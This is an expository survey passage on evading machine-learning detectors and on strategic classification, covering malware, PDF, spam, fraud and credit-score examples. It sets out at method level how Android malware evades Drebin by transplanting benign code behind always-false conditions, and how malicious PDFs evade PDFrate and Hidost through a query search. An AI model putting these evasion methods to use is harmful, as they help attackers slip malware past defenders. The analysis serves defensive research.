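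## The cost of changing malware, spam and tabular records

Most of the attacks and proofs so far measure how hard a change is for the attacker by the distance between the features before and after it. But a malware author edits a program, a spammer edits a message and a fraudster edits a record, and software then computes the features from the result. The edited program still has to run, the message still has to persuade someone, and the figures in the record have to agree with each other. A small change in the features may therefore be impossible to make, while a large one may be easy.

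### From a file to its features

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a detector takes as input. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its features, $x=\varphi(z)$. An attacker working in feature space looks for a change $\delta$ such that $x+\delta$ evades the detector. The attacker must then find a real object $z'$ with $\varphi(z')=x+\delta$, which is known as the inverse feature-mapping problem.

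Building an input with the features an attacker wants is fairly easy for images, because the attacker can set each pixel independently and follow the network's gradient back to the pixels. It is much harder for Drebin, an Android malware detector that records which strings occur in an app. Many different apps have the same features, some combinations of features can't occur in a working app, and there is no gradient to follow from a list of strings back to code.

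Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on a real attack:

1. The attacker can use only the transformations available to her, such as adding code but not removing it.
2. The changed object must keep the behaviour she needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice this means passing a set of tests.
3. The object must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
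4. The change must survive whatever the defender does before classification, such as compressing an image or deleting code that never runs. One earlier attack added permissions to an Android app without any code that used them, and a defender could find and remove those.

Meeting these constraints usually alters other features. To add a call to a system function, for example, the attacker must supply valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call the additional changes side-effect features, $\eta$, and the finished object has the features $x+\delta+\eta$. Side effects can raise or lower the score, and the attacker often can't calculate them in advance.

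A real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists, because if an object evades the classifier, so does its list of features. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce every allowed change in the features exactly, as she can with pixels. A proof about features alone rules out real attacks only if it covers every list of features that real edits can produce. For example, a proof that covers changes to at most 10 features does not cover a single edit that changes 50.

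### Transplanting code into Android malware

Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on Drebin and on Sec-SVM, its version with more even weights. The attacker knows the detector's weights and copies code from benign apps into her malware:

1. She picks a feature that lowers the score and finds benign apps that contain it.
2. She cuts out the code with that feature, along with everything it calls and the statements that prepare its inputs.
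3. She inserts this slice into a very simple app to see which other features it brings, and discards it if its total effect is to raise the score.
4. She adds slices to the malware, starting with those that lower its score most, until it passes.

The attacker puts each slice behind a condition that is always false, so the app behaves as it did before. The condition is hard to analyse automatically, so tools that remove unreachable code don't delete the slice. To keep the app inconspicuous, she rejects any slice that would add more than one new permission, or a permission that Android's documentation lists as dangerous.

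The dataset contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malware. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, the standard detector caught 5,330 before any attack and Sec-SVM caught 4,108. Whenever the transplant software ran without an error, the altered app evaded the detector that had caught the original. The software failed on some apps, so an attacker's overall success rate would be somewhat below 100%. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than 2,000. Starting each altered app on an emulator shows only that it isn't obviously broken.

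Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, as its designers intended, but a single slice of transplanted code can change many features at once. Suppose the malware's score is 2 above the threshold, and one slice adds a feature with a weight of −1 and eleven side-effect features whose weights sum to −1.2. The score falls by 2.2 and the malware passes after one transplant, which an ℓ0 cost would count as 12 changes. Pierazzi and colleagues also compared general statistics of the altered apps with those of benign apps. In these statistics, the apps altered to evade Sec-SVM differed little from those altered to evade the standard detector. They conclude that counting changed features overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness.

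This is convincing in the case of an attacker with good transplant software, but evenly spread weights may still stop an attacker with worse tools. Pierazzi and colleagues mention an earlier transplant method that tended to break apps after about 10 changes, while evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 changes on average.

A defender could also use a detector whose score can only rise when someone adds a feature, so adding benign code wouldn't help an attacker. In a study of Windows malware that Pierazzi and colleagues cite, such a detector raised many false alarms and its detection rate was 13% lower on average. Pierazzi and colleagues suspect that an attacker could get around it by transplanting a small amount of malicious code into a benign app, but they didn't test this.

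### Evading PDF detectors with yes-or-no answers

An attacker can also search among real files without knowing any features. In Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, the attacker wants to email a malicious PDF and can learn only whether the mail provider's detector accepts a given file. She has a program that randomly inserts, deletes or replaces parts of a PDF. She also has a sandbox, an isolated system in which she opens each file to check that it still does its damage. Unlike Biggio and colleagues' attacker, she removes content as well as adding it, and she discards files that stop working.

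The attacker can't tell from a yes-or-no answer whether she is getting closer, but Dang and colleagues found a way to derive a number from such answers. If she keeps making random edits, the file will eventually stop working, after $m$ edits, and the detector will eventually accept it, first doing so after $r$ edits. If $r<m$, the detector accepted a file that still worked, so the attack succeeded. Otherwise, $m-r$ measures how far she is from success. For one file in their tests, $m$ was 42 and $r$ was 60, which gives −18.

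With the settings they chose, the search runs as follows:

1. Generate 20 random sequences of edits from the current files.
2. Find $m$ for each sequence by repeated halving, on the assumption that a broken file stays broken.
3. Query the detector in a similar way to look for a sequence with $r<m$. If there is one, use its first accepted file and stop.
4. Otherwise, keep the five sequences with the highest $m-r$. In each, go back to the file three quarters of the way to the point where it stops working, and repeat from these five files.

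The experiment used 500 malicious PDFs and two detectors, PDFrate and Hidost. For each file and detector, the search found a working version that passed. Against Hidost, it took about 5 minutes per file on average, compared with 6.7 hours for making random edits and checking after each one. The files came from an earlier study that included only PDFs the editing software could handle, so the 100% success rate may not hold for malicious PDFs in general. The sandbox checked for particular network requests and system calls, not whether the document would look normal to the person who opened it.

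They then made the detectors stricter and limited the attacker to 2,500 queries per file. The table shows the share of files for which each attack succeeded.

| Detector and threshold | Random edits with halving | Earlier attack that sees scores | Dang and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, 0.35 instead of 0.5 | 5% | 26% | 35% |
| Hidost, −0.75 instead of 0 | 8% | 50% | 62% |

Their search beat an attack that could see the detector's numerical scores, probably because their search also considered how close each file was to breaking. Hiding the scores, which other researchers had proposed as a defence, therefore gives little protection.

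A stricter threshold helped more, and it may have little downside for the defender. PDFrate's designers reported that its accuracy on ordinary files hardly changed for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8. Dang and colleagues also suggest that a detector could store past queries, because an attacker usually has to submit hundreds of files that resemble one another. The detector would then work partly by matching new files against the attacker's earlier failed attempts.

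The attacker's real costs here are queries to the detector and sandbox runs, which took about 45 seconds each. An ℓp norm measures neither.

### Swapping one word for another

An easier way for a spammer to preserve her meaning is to reword the message. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, study attackers who replace one feature with another that serves the same purpose. The paper's examples include synonyms, respellings and Unix commands, since a malicious script can copy a file in more than one way.

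Lowd and Meek's cost adds up the weighted changes to each feature. With yes/no features and equal weights, it is the Hamming distance between the two feature lists, and replacing a word counts as two changes. Li and Vorobeychik instead give each feature $i$ a set $F_i$ of acceptable substitutes, which includes the feature itself. The cost of turning the ideal message $x^0$ into $x'$ is then

$$c(x',x^0)=\sum_i\;\min_{j\in F_i,\;x'_j\ne x^0_j} a_i\,|x'_j-x^0_i| .$$

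The minimum is over the substitutes that the attacker has added or removed. If there are none, the term is zero.

Suppose "money" and "cash" are substitutes, with $a_i=1$, and the spammer replaces "money" with "cash". The term for "money" is zero because its original value of 1 can be compared with the new value of "cash", which is also 1. The term for "cash" is zero because its original value of 0 can be compared with the new value of "money", which is also 0. The total cost of the swap is therefore 0, but deleting "money" without replacing it has a cost of 1.

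Suppose a message scores 3 above a filter's threshold. It contains "money", which has a weight of 2, and "loan", which has a weight of 1.5. "Cash" and "credit" have weights of only 0.2 each.

| Change | Score falls by | Hamming distance | Cost with substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "money" and "loan" | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Replace them with "cash" and "credit" | 3.1 | 4 | 0 |

Both versions of the spam email get past the filter, but only the second still offers a loan. The second is farther from the original in Hamming distance, and a defender who assumed that spammers make at most three changes would rule it out.

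A cost of zero per substitution is too low, since few synonyms are perfect and a message full of respellings looks odd. Even so, the formula is closer to the spammer's real costs than one that counts each swap as two changes. In simulated attacks on the Enron emails, Li and Vorobeychik found that allowing substitutions considerably lowered the cost of evasion, and that the reduction grew with the number of substitutes allowed.

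Their simpler defence merges each group of substitutes into one feature, which is present if any member of the group is. Replacing "money" with "cash" then leaves the score unchanged. They report that this made detectors significantly harder to evade. But it works only for substitutions the defender has thought of, and the filter can no longer learn from which word was used. If legitimate senders write "credit" and spammers write "loan", merging the two loses a useful clue.

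Their second defence treats the problem as a Stackelberg game and chooses a linear detector that does well after each spammer has responded to it. To keep the calculation manageable, they group the spam into 100 clusters, with one simulated spammer for each, and add possible responses only as the simulated attacks find them. They report better results than earlier methods, but the method still needs a lot of computation.

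### Whether using fewer features weakens a detector

Defenders often keep only the most informative features, which saves computing time and stops the detector from fitting chance patterns. Li and Vorobeychik argue that this can help the attacker. If "cash" adds little information beyond "money", the defender may drop it, and the spammer can then replace "money" with "cash", which the filter doesn't check.

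They trained four kinds of detector on the Enron emails, using between 5 and 1,000 words as features, chosen by how much each word's frequency differed between spam and legitimate mail. For each detector, they looked for the smallest number of words that gave the lowest error. This number tended to be higher under attack, so a defender who ignores attackers will tend to keep too few words.

*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* also warns against ordinary feature selection, based mainly on earlier studies. Its own experiments compare ordinary selection, which maximises accuracy, with an alternative that chooses the same number of features. The alternative maximises accuracy plus a weight $\lambda$ times the average number of changes an attacker needs to evade the classifier.

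When the attacker could change up to 20 words per message, the alternative caught significantly more spam, and it did about as well without an attack. It also usually did better on malicious PDFs, but those results varied more. The attacker could add keywords to a PDF but not remove them. The alternative mostly chose keywords that were more common in malware, which the attacker couldn't hide, rather than keywords typical of legitimate files, which are easy to add.

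The method is slow because the defender has to train and attack a new detector for each set of features. Measuring how evenly a linear detector's weights are spread might be a quicker alternative, but across 200 detectors this evenness had almost no correlation with the number of changes needed to evade them.

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, reach the opposite conclusion about using fewer features. They trained logistic regression, a linear method, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which drops features by setting their weights to zero. They then looked for the smallest change that altered each decision and divided its ℓp size by $f^{1/p}$, where $f$ is the number of features left. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the result is the size of the change as a fraction of the largest possible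 size.

On images of the digits 7 and 9, reducing 784 pixels to 10 raised this relative cost fourfold for ℓ1, sevenfold for ℓ2 and tenfold for ℓ∞, while accuracy fell by about 4.5%. Before the division, the ℓ1 cost with 10 pixels was a third of that with all 784. The two ℓ1 figures are inconsistent, since the division should turn a third into an increase of about 26 times, not four. Whichever figure is correct, the relative ℓ1 cost rose and the absolute cost fell.

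Suppose two linear detectors give an input a margin of 1. One has 100 features, each with a weight of 0.1, and the other has 10 features, each with a weight of 0.25.

| Smallest change that reaches the threshold | 100 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 | 4 |
| ℓ1, divided by the number of features | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With yes/no features, the attacker has to change 10 words in the first case and 4 in the second. The 4 words are a larger share of the second filter's features than the 10 are of the first's, but changing them takes less work.

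The dual norm explains why the measurements mostly don't conflict. The ℓ1 cost of evasion depends on the largest absolute weight, which tends to grow when the detector relies on fewer features. The ℓ∞ cost depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which Bao and colleagues penalise. Their method can therefore make a detector easier to evade with large changes to a few features but harder to evade with small changes to all of them.

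The disagreement is over which cost matters. Bao and colleagues defend the relative cost by arguing that a proportionally larger change is easier to spot. They found that the statistical difference between altered and ordinary inputs grew as they removed features. But the difference between two sets of ordinary inputs grew at about the same rate, so it isn't clear that the altered inputs became easier to spot.

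Bao and colleagues also assume that dropped features are probably of little use to an attacker. This is reasonable for pixels at the edge of an image, which are nearly always blank, but not for synonyms, which may give the filter no new information and still be very useful to a spammer. A spammer's effort depends on how many words she changes, not on their share of the filter's vocabulary, so for spam the absolute count is the better guide and ordinary feature selection is a risk. The same is true of malware if the attacker edits features one at a time. If she transplants code, neither the count nor the share measures her effort well.

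### Pricing changes to records in money

Banks and online shops use detectors on tabular records, such as card payments or account histories, in which each column has its own meaning and some columns depend on others. If a record shows 10 payments, a total of $1,000 and an average of $100, an attacker who changes the number of payments to 5 must also change the total or the average. Changing only the number of payments gives a smaller ℓ0 distance than changing two columns, but a simple check would catch the resulting record because its values are inconsistent.

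Even when a change is possible, its size under these norms may not match what it costs the attacker. Tabular data often represents a category, such as email provider, with one yes/no feature for each option. Switching providers then changes two features by 1 each, for an ℓ1 distance of 2, though a new email address is free. Account age might be a single feature, divided by 20 years to scale it between 0 and 1. Making the account a year older changes that feature by only 0.05, but the fraudster may have to buy an older account for, say, $40. The ℓ1 norm therefore treats the free change as 40 times as large as the expensive one.

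A defender can instead express the attack cost in money. Lowd and Meek's formula can partly do this if each weight $a_i$ is the price of changing feature $i$ by one unit. But some prices don't grow with the size of the change. For example, a new phone number costs the same whichever digits it has. Other prices depend on the direction of the change. A fraudster can add purchases to an account's history but can't remove them. A cost that differs between the two directions is not a metric, so the half-difference bound doesn't apply to it directly.

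Measuring the cost of an attack in money also lets us compare it with what the attack earns. Like Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, a fraudster will disguise a payment only if the payment earns more than the disguise costs. Suppose she wants to make four fraudulent purchases of $50 and one of $2,000, and two detectors would each flag all five if she didn't disguise them.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
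|---|---|---|
| Cost of disguising a $50 purchase | $60 | $30 |
| Cost of disguising the $2,000 purchase | $60 | $2,500 |
| Purchases that pass if she can spend up to $40 on each | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Purchases worth disguising | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Total value of those purchases | $2,000 | $200 |

With a fixed limit of $40 per purchase, detector A looks perfectly robust and detector B looks poor. But a fraudster seeking profit would ignore the limit for the large purchase, and detector A would let through ten times as much fraud by value as detector B. Counting the purchases worth disguising doesn't correct this, because it treats $50 and $2,000 as equally serious.

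The comparison depends on accurate prices. If the fraudster can buy a stolen account for $500 that gets the large purchase past detector B, that purchase becomes worth disguising too, and detector B lets through $2,200.

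## People who change their features to pass a rule

A fraudster's payment should always be rejected, but a loan applicant who raises her credit score before applying may be someone who would repay the loan. Strategic classification studies cases like the applicant's, in which an institution publishes a rule and people who want a favourable decision learn what it rewards. They can then change their features, though doing so takes money or effort.

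Robust accuracy treats every altered input as an attempt to get a wrong answer. But when people change their features to pass a rule, a change harms the institution only if the person who makes it is unqualified, as *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out. If a qualified person changes her features and passes, the decision is correct.

### The published rule and the response

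*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that wants to admit students who will do well. Success at school is highly correlated with the number of books in the parents' home. But books are fairly cheap, so if the school used this number to select students, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

Their model has two moves. First, the institution publishes a rule $f$, which assigns 1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every list of features. Then each person changes her features from $x$ to the $y$ that maximises

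$$f(y)-c(x,y),$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the cost of the change. Being accepted instead of rejected is worth 2, so a person whom the rule would reject moves to the cheapest accepted point if this costs less than 2. Otherwise she stays where she is, as does anyone whom the rule already accepts. The institution wants its decisions after these moves to be right about people's original features. The order of moves is the same as in the Stackelberg games against spammers.

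Suppose a lender knows that applicants with a credit score of 600 or more will repay and that the others won't. Applicants find it worthwhile to raise their scores by up to 50 points to get a loan, but no more. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 600, everyone who starts at 550 or above will pass. If it publishes 650 instead, applicants between 600 and 649 raise their scores to 650 and pass, while someone at 599 would need 51 more points and doesn't try. The lender then makes no mistakes, even though many of the scores it receives are inflated.

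### Costs that lead to a simple rule

Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if it has the form

$$c(x,y)=\max\big(0,\;c_2(y)-c_1(x)\big).$$

For books, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both the price of the collection. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50, and going back costs nothing, so this cost isn't a metric.

With a separable cost, the institution needs only a threshold on $c_2$. Wherever people start, the accepted point with the lowest $c_2$ costs the least to reach. If its $c_2$ is $s$, a person at $x$ passes exactly when $c_1(x)>s-2$. The same people would pass under the rule "accept if $c_2(y)\ge s$", so the institution loses nothing by using it. To choose $s$, it can take a sample of people whose qualifications it knows, work out who would pass for each possible $s$, and pick the $s$ with the fewest mistakes.

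This works even if the true difference between qualified and unqualified people is too complicated for any efficient method to learn. But the result only guarantees accuracy close to the best that a published rule can achieve, which may be poor because of gaming. For example, if books were the only feature and cost nothing, the school could only admit everyone or no one.

Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They trained their rule on a linear cost function, which multiplies the change in each of 15 features by a weight and adds the results. Removing a web address had a high weight because the spam would lose its purpose, while changing the number of words had a low one. In the tests, simulated spammers responded to a different cost function, which combined the squared Euclidean distance with a linear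 cost that had somewhat different weights. The rule still outperformed a standard linear SVM, even when the spammers did little gaming.

*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeated this set-up and found that a detector trained without regard to gaming fell from 81% accuracy to about 54%, where guessing gives 50%. It also identified a weakness of linear costs. If adding a unit of followers costs 1 and removing a unit of web addresses also costs 1, then adding a unit of web addresses costs −1, and adding a unit of both costs 1 − 1 = 0. A spammer can therefore gain followers at no cost by putting more web addresses in her message. In both papers the spammers respond to costs that the researchers chose, so the experiments show what the model implies but not how real spammers behave.

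### Costs that make the problem hard

Hardt and colleagues extend their method to cost functions that are the minimum of $k$ separable ones, as when people have $k$ ways to change their features and choose the one with the lowest cost. The computing time grows exponentially with $k$. Every cost function on a finite population has this form, but $k$ may have to be very large.

Hardt and colleagues prove that for metrics in general, it is NP-hard to get within a small margin of the best possible accuracy, where the margin shrinks as the population grows. The triangle inequality, which gave nearest-neighbour detectors their certified radius, does not remove this difficulty. The proof uses a metric in which any two different points are either 1.5 or 2.5 apart. These distances always satisfy the triangle inequality, because any two of them add up to at least 3. People will move a distance of 1.5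 but not 2.5, so the metric can represent any two-way network of who can move where. Choosing which points in such a network to accept can be as hard as 3-SAT.

Suppose an institution accepts $x$ if $w^\top x+b\ge 0$, and everyone is willing to make a change of size up to $r$ under the same norm. Each person can then raise her score by at most $r\,\|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm, as for an attacker facing a linear detector. Gaming has the same effect as lowering the threshold by this amount, so the institution can undo it by raising the threshold by the same amount. A seminorm, unlike a norm, can give some nonzero changes size zero. Any feature that people can change in this way must have a weight of zero, or everyone will be able to raise their score without limit and pass.

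*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) studies how many examples an institution needs to learn a good rule. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. The larger it is, the more examples the institution needs. The strategic VC dimension is defined the same way, but uses the labels that people receive after they change their features.

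| Cost of changing features | Rules | Strategic VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | Any | At most 2 |
| One norm for everyone | Linear, $d$ features | $d+1$, as without gaming |
| One seminorm for everyone, $k$ independent free directions | Linear, $d$ features | $d+1-k$ |
| A different norm for each person | Linear, 2 features | Can be infinite |

The last row is a problem because people's circumstances do differ. Two applicants may have identical features, but one can easily improve her test score and the other her essay. Without gaming, any rule would treat them the same. With gaming, a rule that uses only test scores can accept the first and reject the second, and a rule that uses only essays can do the reverse. A lenient rule accepts both, and a strict one rejects both. With more applicants, and suitable differences in how easily each can change each feature, the institution can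 produce any pattern of decisions by changing the weights. A perfect fit to its sample may therefore be no evidence that a rule will work on new applicants.

Sundaram and colleagues also let people differ in how much they want to be accepted. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, people with paid leave tended to want a test, while some people without it preferred not to be tested because they feared losing income. These differences don't change the figures for linear rules with a shared cost, but they affect how long it takes to compute a rule. Assume that some linear rule makes no mistakes on the sample after everyone has responded:

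- With one seminorm for everyone, the institution can find such a rule in polynomial time if every unqualified person wants acceptance at least as much as any qualified person does. This covers the case in which everyone wants it equally.
- If preferences can vary in any way, the same task is NP-hard, even with Euclidean costs.
- With a different norm for each person, it is NP-hard even if everyone unqualified wants acceptance at least as much as everyone qualified. It becomes polynomial if no qualified person wants to be accepted, which is a reasonable assumption about an attacker and a strange one about loan applicants.

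The first of these results is consistent with the hardness proof of Hardt and colleagues, because that proof allows any metric and any rule. The result depends on the rules being linear. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs a class of rules with a VC dimension of 1 whose strategic VC dimension is infinite, however short the distance people can move.

### Misjudging what people can do

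The lender in the earlier example chose 650 because it believed applicants could add 50 points. The table shows what happens if that belief is wrong.

| Points that applicants can really add | Lowest starting score that passes | Mistakes with a cut-off of 650 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 620 | Rejects qualified applicants from 600 to 619 |
| 50 | 600 | None |
| 70 | 580 | Accepts unqualified applicants from 580 to 599 |

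A lender that overestimates how much applicants can raise their scores harms qualified people, because the rule relies on them raising their scores to pass. If the lender assumes 70 points when the truth is 50, it sets the cut-off at 670 and rejects qualified applicants from 600 to 619, who can't reach it. Assuming the worst is therefore not the safe choice here, though defenders who are unsure how much an attacker can change usually do so.

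Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study linear rules when the cost of changing features depends on a norm of the change, with an unknown matrix that sets the features' relative costs. They prove that for any two different matrices, there is a population in which each cost has a perfect rule, but every rule that is perfect under one cost does badly under the other. If a share $p$ of the population is qualified, with $p$ at most one half, the error is $p$ when a rule that is perfect under one of the costs is used under the other, and $1-p$ in the reverse case.

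Credit scores can illustrate the construction. Suppose every unqualified applicant has a score of 599.8, every qualified one has 600.2, and 30% are qualified. A lender that thinks applicants can add 50 points might set the cut-off at 650. If they can add only 49, the qualified applicants reach at most 649.2 and are all rejected, an error of 30%. A lender that thinks they can add 49 might set the cut-off at 649. If they can add 50, all the unqualified applicants can pass by reaching 649.8, an error of 70%.

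Real populations aren't crowded around the cut-off like this, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also work out the error when each class has a normal distribution. In this case, with a single score, slightly misjudging how far people can move their scores does little harm. Suppose qualified applicants average 650 and unqualified applicants average 550, each group has a standard deviation of 25, and the groups are the same size. If the distance people can move is judged correctly, the best rule is wrong 2.3% of the time. By their formula, misjudging that distance by 10 points raises the error to 3.1%, by 20 points to 5.9% and by 50 points to 25%.

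An error in the estimated cost of changing a feature does more harm when that cost is low. Suppose someone will accept a total cost of 2. She can move 2 units if each costs 1, and 1.98 units if each costs 1.01. But if a unit costs 0.01 instead of 0.02, she can move 200 units instead of 100. The cost error is 0.01 in both cases, but the error in how far she moves is about 5,000 times as large in the second. With many features, such errors can add up, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that the classifier's extra error rate can approach one half.

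### Choosing a rule for a range of costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose that the institution specify a set of plausible costs and choose the minimax rule, the one whose worst result over the set is best. Suppose the lender knows only that applicants can add between 30 and 50 points, and that their scores are evenly spread.

| Cut-off | Mistakes if they can add 30 | Mistakes if they can add 50 |
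|---|---|---|
| 630 | None | Accepts 580 to 599 |
| 640 | Rejects 600 to 609 | Accepts 590 to 599 |
| 650 | Rejects 600 to 619 | None |

The minimax cut-off is 640. It misclassifies some scores in both of these cases, but it reduces the worst case from twenty misclassified scores to ten.

For rules with many features, they train with a modified hinge loss. With $y=1$ for a qualified person and $-1$ for an unqualified one, the loss is

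$$\max\big(0,\;1-y\,(w^\top x+b+u\,\|w\|_*)\big),$$

where $u$ is the largest change that a person will make. The term $u\,\|w\|_*$ is the most that anyone can add to her score. It raises the loss on unqualified people and lowers it on qualified ones. The second effect makes the loss non-convex, so a search that always moves downhill may stop at a poor rule. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld remove the problem by adding a penalty of $\lambda u\,\|w\|_*$, where $\lambda$ is at least the share of qualified people. Xu and colleagues derived a dual-norm penalty from attacks on training data, and here it also makes the best rule easier to find. An ordinary ℓ2 penalty would have to be far heavier if any feature were very cheap to change.

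The cost affects this loss only through $\|w\|_*$, so for a given rule the institution can find the worst plausible cost by searching over one number. It then adjusts the rule to do better against that cost, and repeats. After $T$ rounds, the gap between its worst-case loss and the best possible one is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt T$.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld report no experiments, and their guarantee doesn't hold if the true cost is outside the chosen set. Their method is meant for institutions that can't do a trial run. Other institutions can learn the cost from how people behave. If a lender knows how scores were distributed before it published its cut-off of 650, it can measure the share of applicants who now score exactly 650. If that matches the share who used to score between 620 and 650, people can add about 30 points. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld cite several methods that learn this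 way over repeated rounds, but these only limit the total number of mistakes and may do badly in any one round.

An institution's own decisions may also make what it has learned out of date. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies cases where the rule changes how hard manipulation is, and cites evidence that lax oversight can make it easier. If the lender's current rule had made gaming easier, its estimate of 30 points would be too low in the next round.

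### Whether people respond as the model assumes

Even a correct cost function is of little use if people don't respond by making the best possible change. The most direct evidence of how people respond comes from a field experiment in Kenya, which Björkegren and colleagues published in 2020. They built an app that resembled those used for digital credit and paid participants if it classified them as high-income. According to *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), participants who saw the rule's weights tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by very different amounts, while those who didn't see them often changed it in the wrong direction.

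This supports the model's basic premise that people respond to a published rule, but offers much less support for the calculation that everyone within 50 points of the cut-off will reach it and nobody else will. Suppose a tenth of the lender's applicants never hear about the cut-off. The qualified ones among them pass if it is 600, but those who score between 600 and 649 fail if it is 650. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* makes the more general point that rules that are optimal for perfectly strategic people can do great harm if people behave differently.

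Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, study people who misjudge how much each feature counts. Their user studies support the idea that people make this error, and their theory shows that it can either help or harm the institution. For example, a lender benefits when an unqualified applicant fails because she spent her effort on a feature that hardly counts, but it loses a good customer when a qualified applicant fails for the same reason. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) also concludes from recent studies that people depart substantially from the rational model, and replaces that model with one based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge gains, losses and probabilities.

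An institution could keep its rule secret instead of predicting how people will respond. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this works for long, since information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. The Kenyan results suggest that people also become harder to predict when they can't see the rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who respond to their own estimate of an unpublished rule.

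### What a stricter rule costs honest applicants

When the lender raises its cut-off from 600 to 650, it stops unqualified applicants by making qualified ones pay for points that they shouldn't need. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this with the social burden, the average cost that a qualified person would have to pay to pass:

$$\mathcal B_+(f)=\mathbb E\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1}c(x,x')\;\Big|\;y=1\Big].$$

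It includes people for whom paying this cost wouldn't be worthwhile.

Suppose qualified applicants are evenly spread over scores from 600 to 799, and applicants can add up to 50 points.

| Cut-off | Unqualified scores that pass | Average points a qualified applicant must add |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 550 to 599 | 0 |
| 625 | 575 to 599 | 1.6 |
| 650 | None | 6.4 |

Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off is general if the cost of changing features depends only on the likelihood of being qualified before and after the change, and if a higher final likelihood always costs more to reach. Any rule is then equivalent to a threshold on this likelihood. Raising the threshold above the level that would be best without gaming makes the institution more accurate up to a point, but every gain in accuracy increases the burden. Hardt and colleagues look for the most accurate rule, which therefore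 has the highest burden of any rule worth considering.

The assumption is strong because it rules out cases like filling an attic with books, which is an easy way to acquire the features of a likely good student. But the basic mechanism doesn't depend on it, since a stricter version of any rule is at least as hard to pass.

The burden can also fall unevenly. If a poorer group pays twice as much per point as another, its burden at each cut-off is twice as high, so the gap between the groups grows from the equivalent of 1.6 points at 625 to 6.4 at 650. The poorer group can add only 25 points for the same money, so a cut-off of 650 excludes its qualified applicants with scores from 600 to 624. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) likewise argues that changing one's features takes money and information, which socially advantaged groups are more likely to have.

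Milli and colleagues show that the gap also grows if features are equally hard to change for both groups but the qualified members of one group tend to have worse features. They found this pattern in 301,536 US credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Assuming that every point is equally hard to gain, the gap in burden increased with the cut-off. Because the study didn't measure how hard points are to gain, it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

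An institution can reply that leniency also harms people. An aid agency that gives money to people who have gamed its rule has less for those in need. Milli and colleagues accept this and recommend a threshold between the two extremes. In the table, a cut-off of 625 prevents half of the wrong acceptances while imposing about a quarter of the burden. Milli and colleagues also suggest dropping features that are expensive to obtain and add little accuracy, as some universities have done with standardised tests.

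### When the change is a real improvement

The lender's rule of 650 treats every added point as gaming, even though an applicant may have raised her score by paying off debts, which could make her more likely to repay. Kleinberg and Raghavan therefore ask which rules lead people to put their effort into changes the institution wants.

In their main example, a teacher wants a student to study, but sees only a test score and a homework score. The student can also cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of each activity has these effects:

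| Activity | Test points | Homework points |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

If only the test counts, the student will cheat, because cheating earns 3 points an hour and studying earns 2. If each score counts for half of the grade, studying earns 2 points an hour and each kind of cheating earns 1.5, so she will study. The balanced rule works because studying improves both scores at once, although cheating would improve either one faster.

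If an hour of studying earned only 1 point on each, no weights would work. The student could replace an hour of studying with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same scores and have 20 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if no such substitution is possible, some linear rule will make the student study, and an efficient algorithm can find the weights. A more complicated rule can't do better, as long as it never penalises a higher score.

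Their model assumes that the teacher knows how effort turns into scores and that the student always wants a higher grade. A loan applicant, by contrast, only needs to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass-or-fail decisions, to costs measured by any ℓp norm, and to people who don't fully understand the rule or the effects of their effort. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies linear rules when changes in features can also improve the outcome. It covers both the case where the institution knows how features affect the outcome and the case where it has to estimate this from data.

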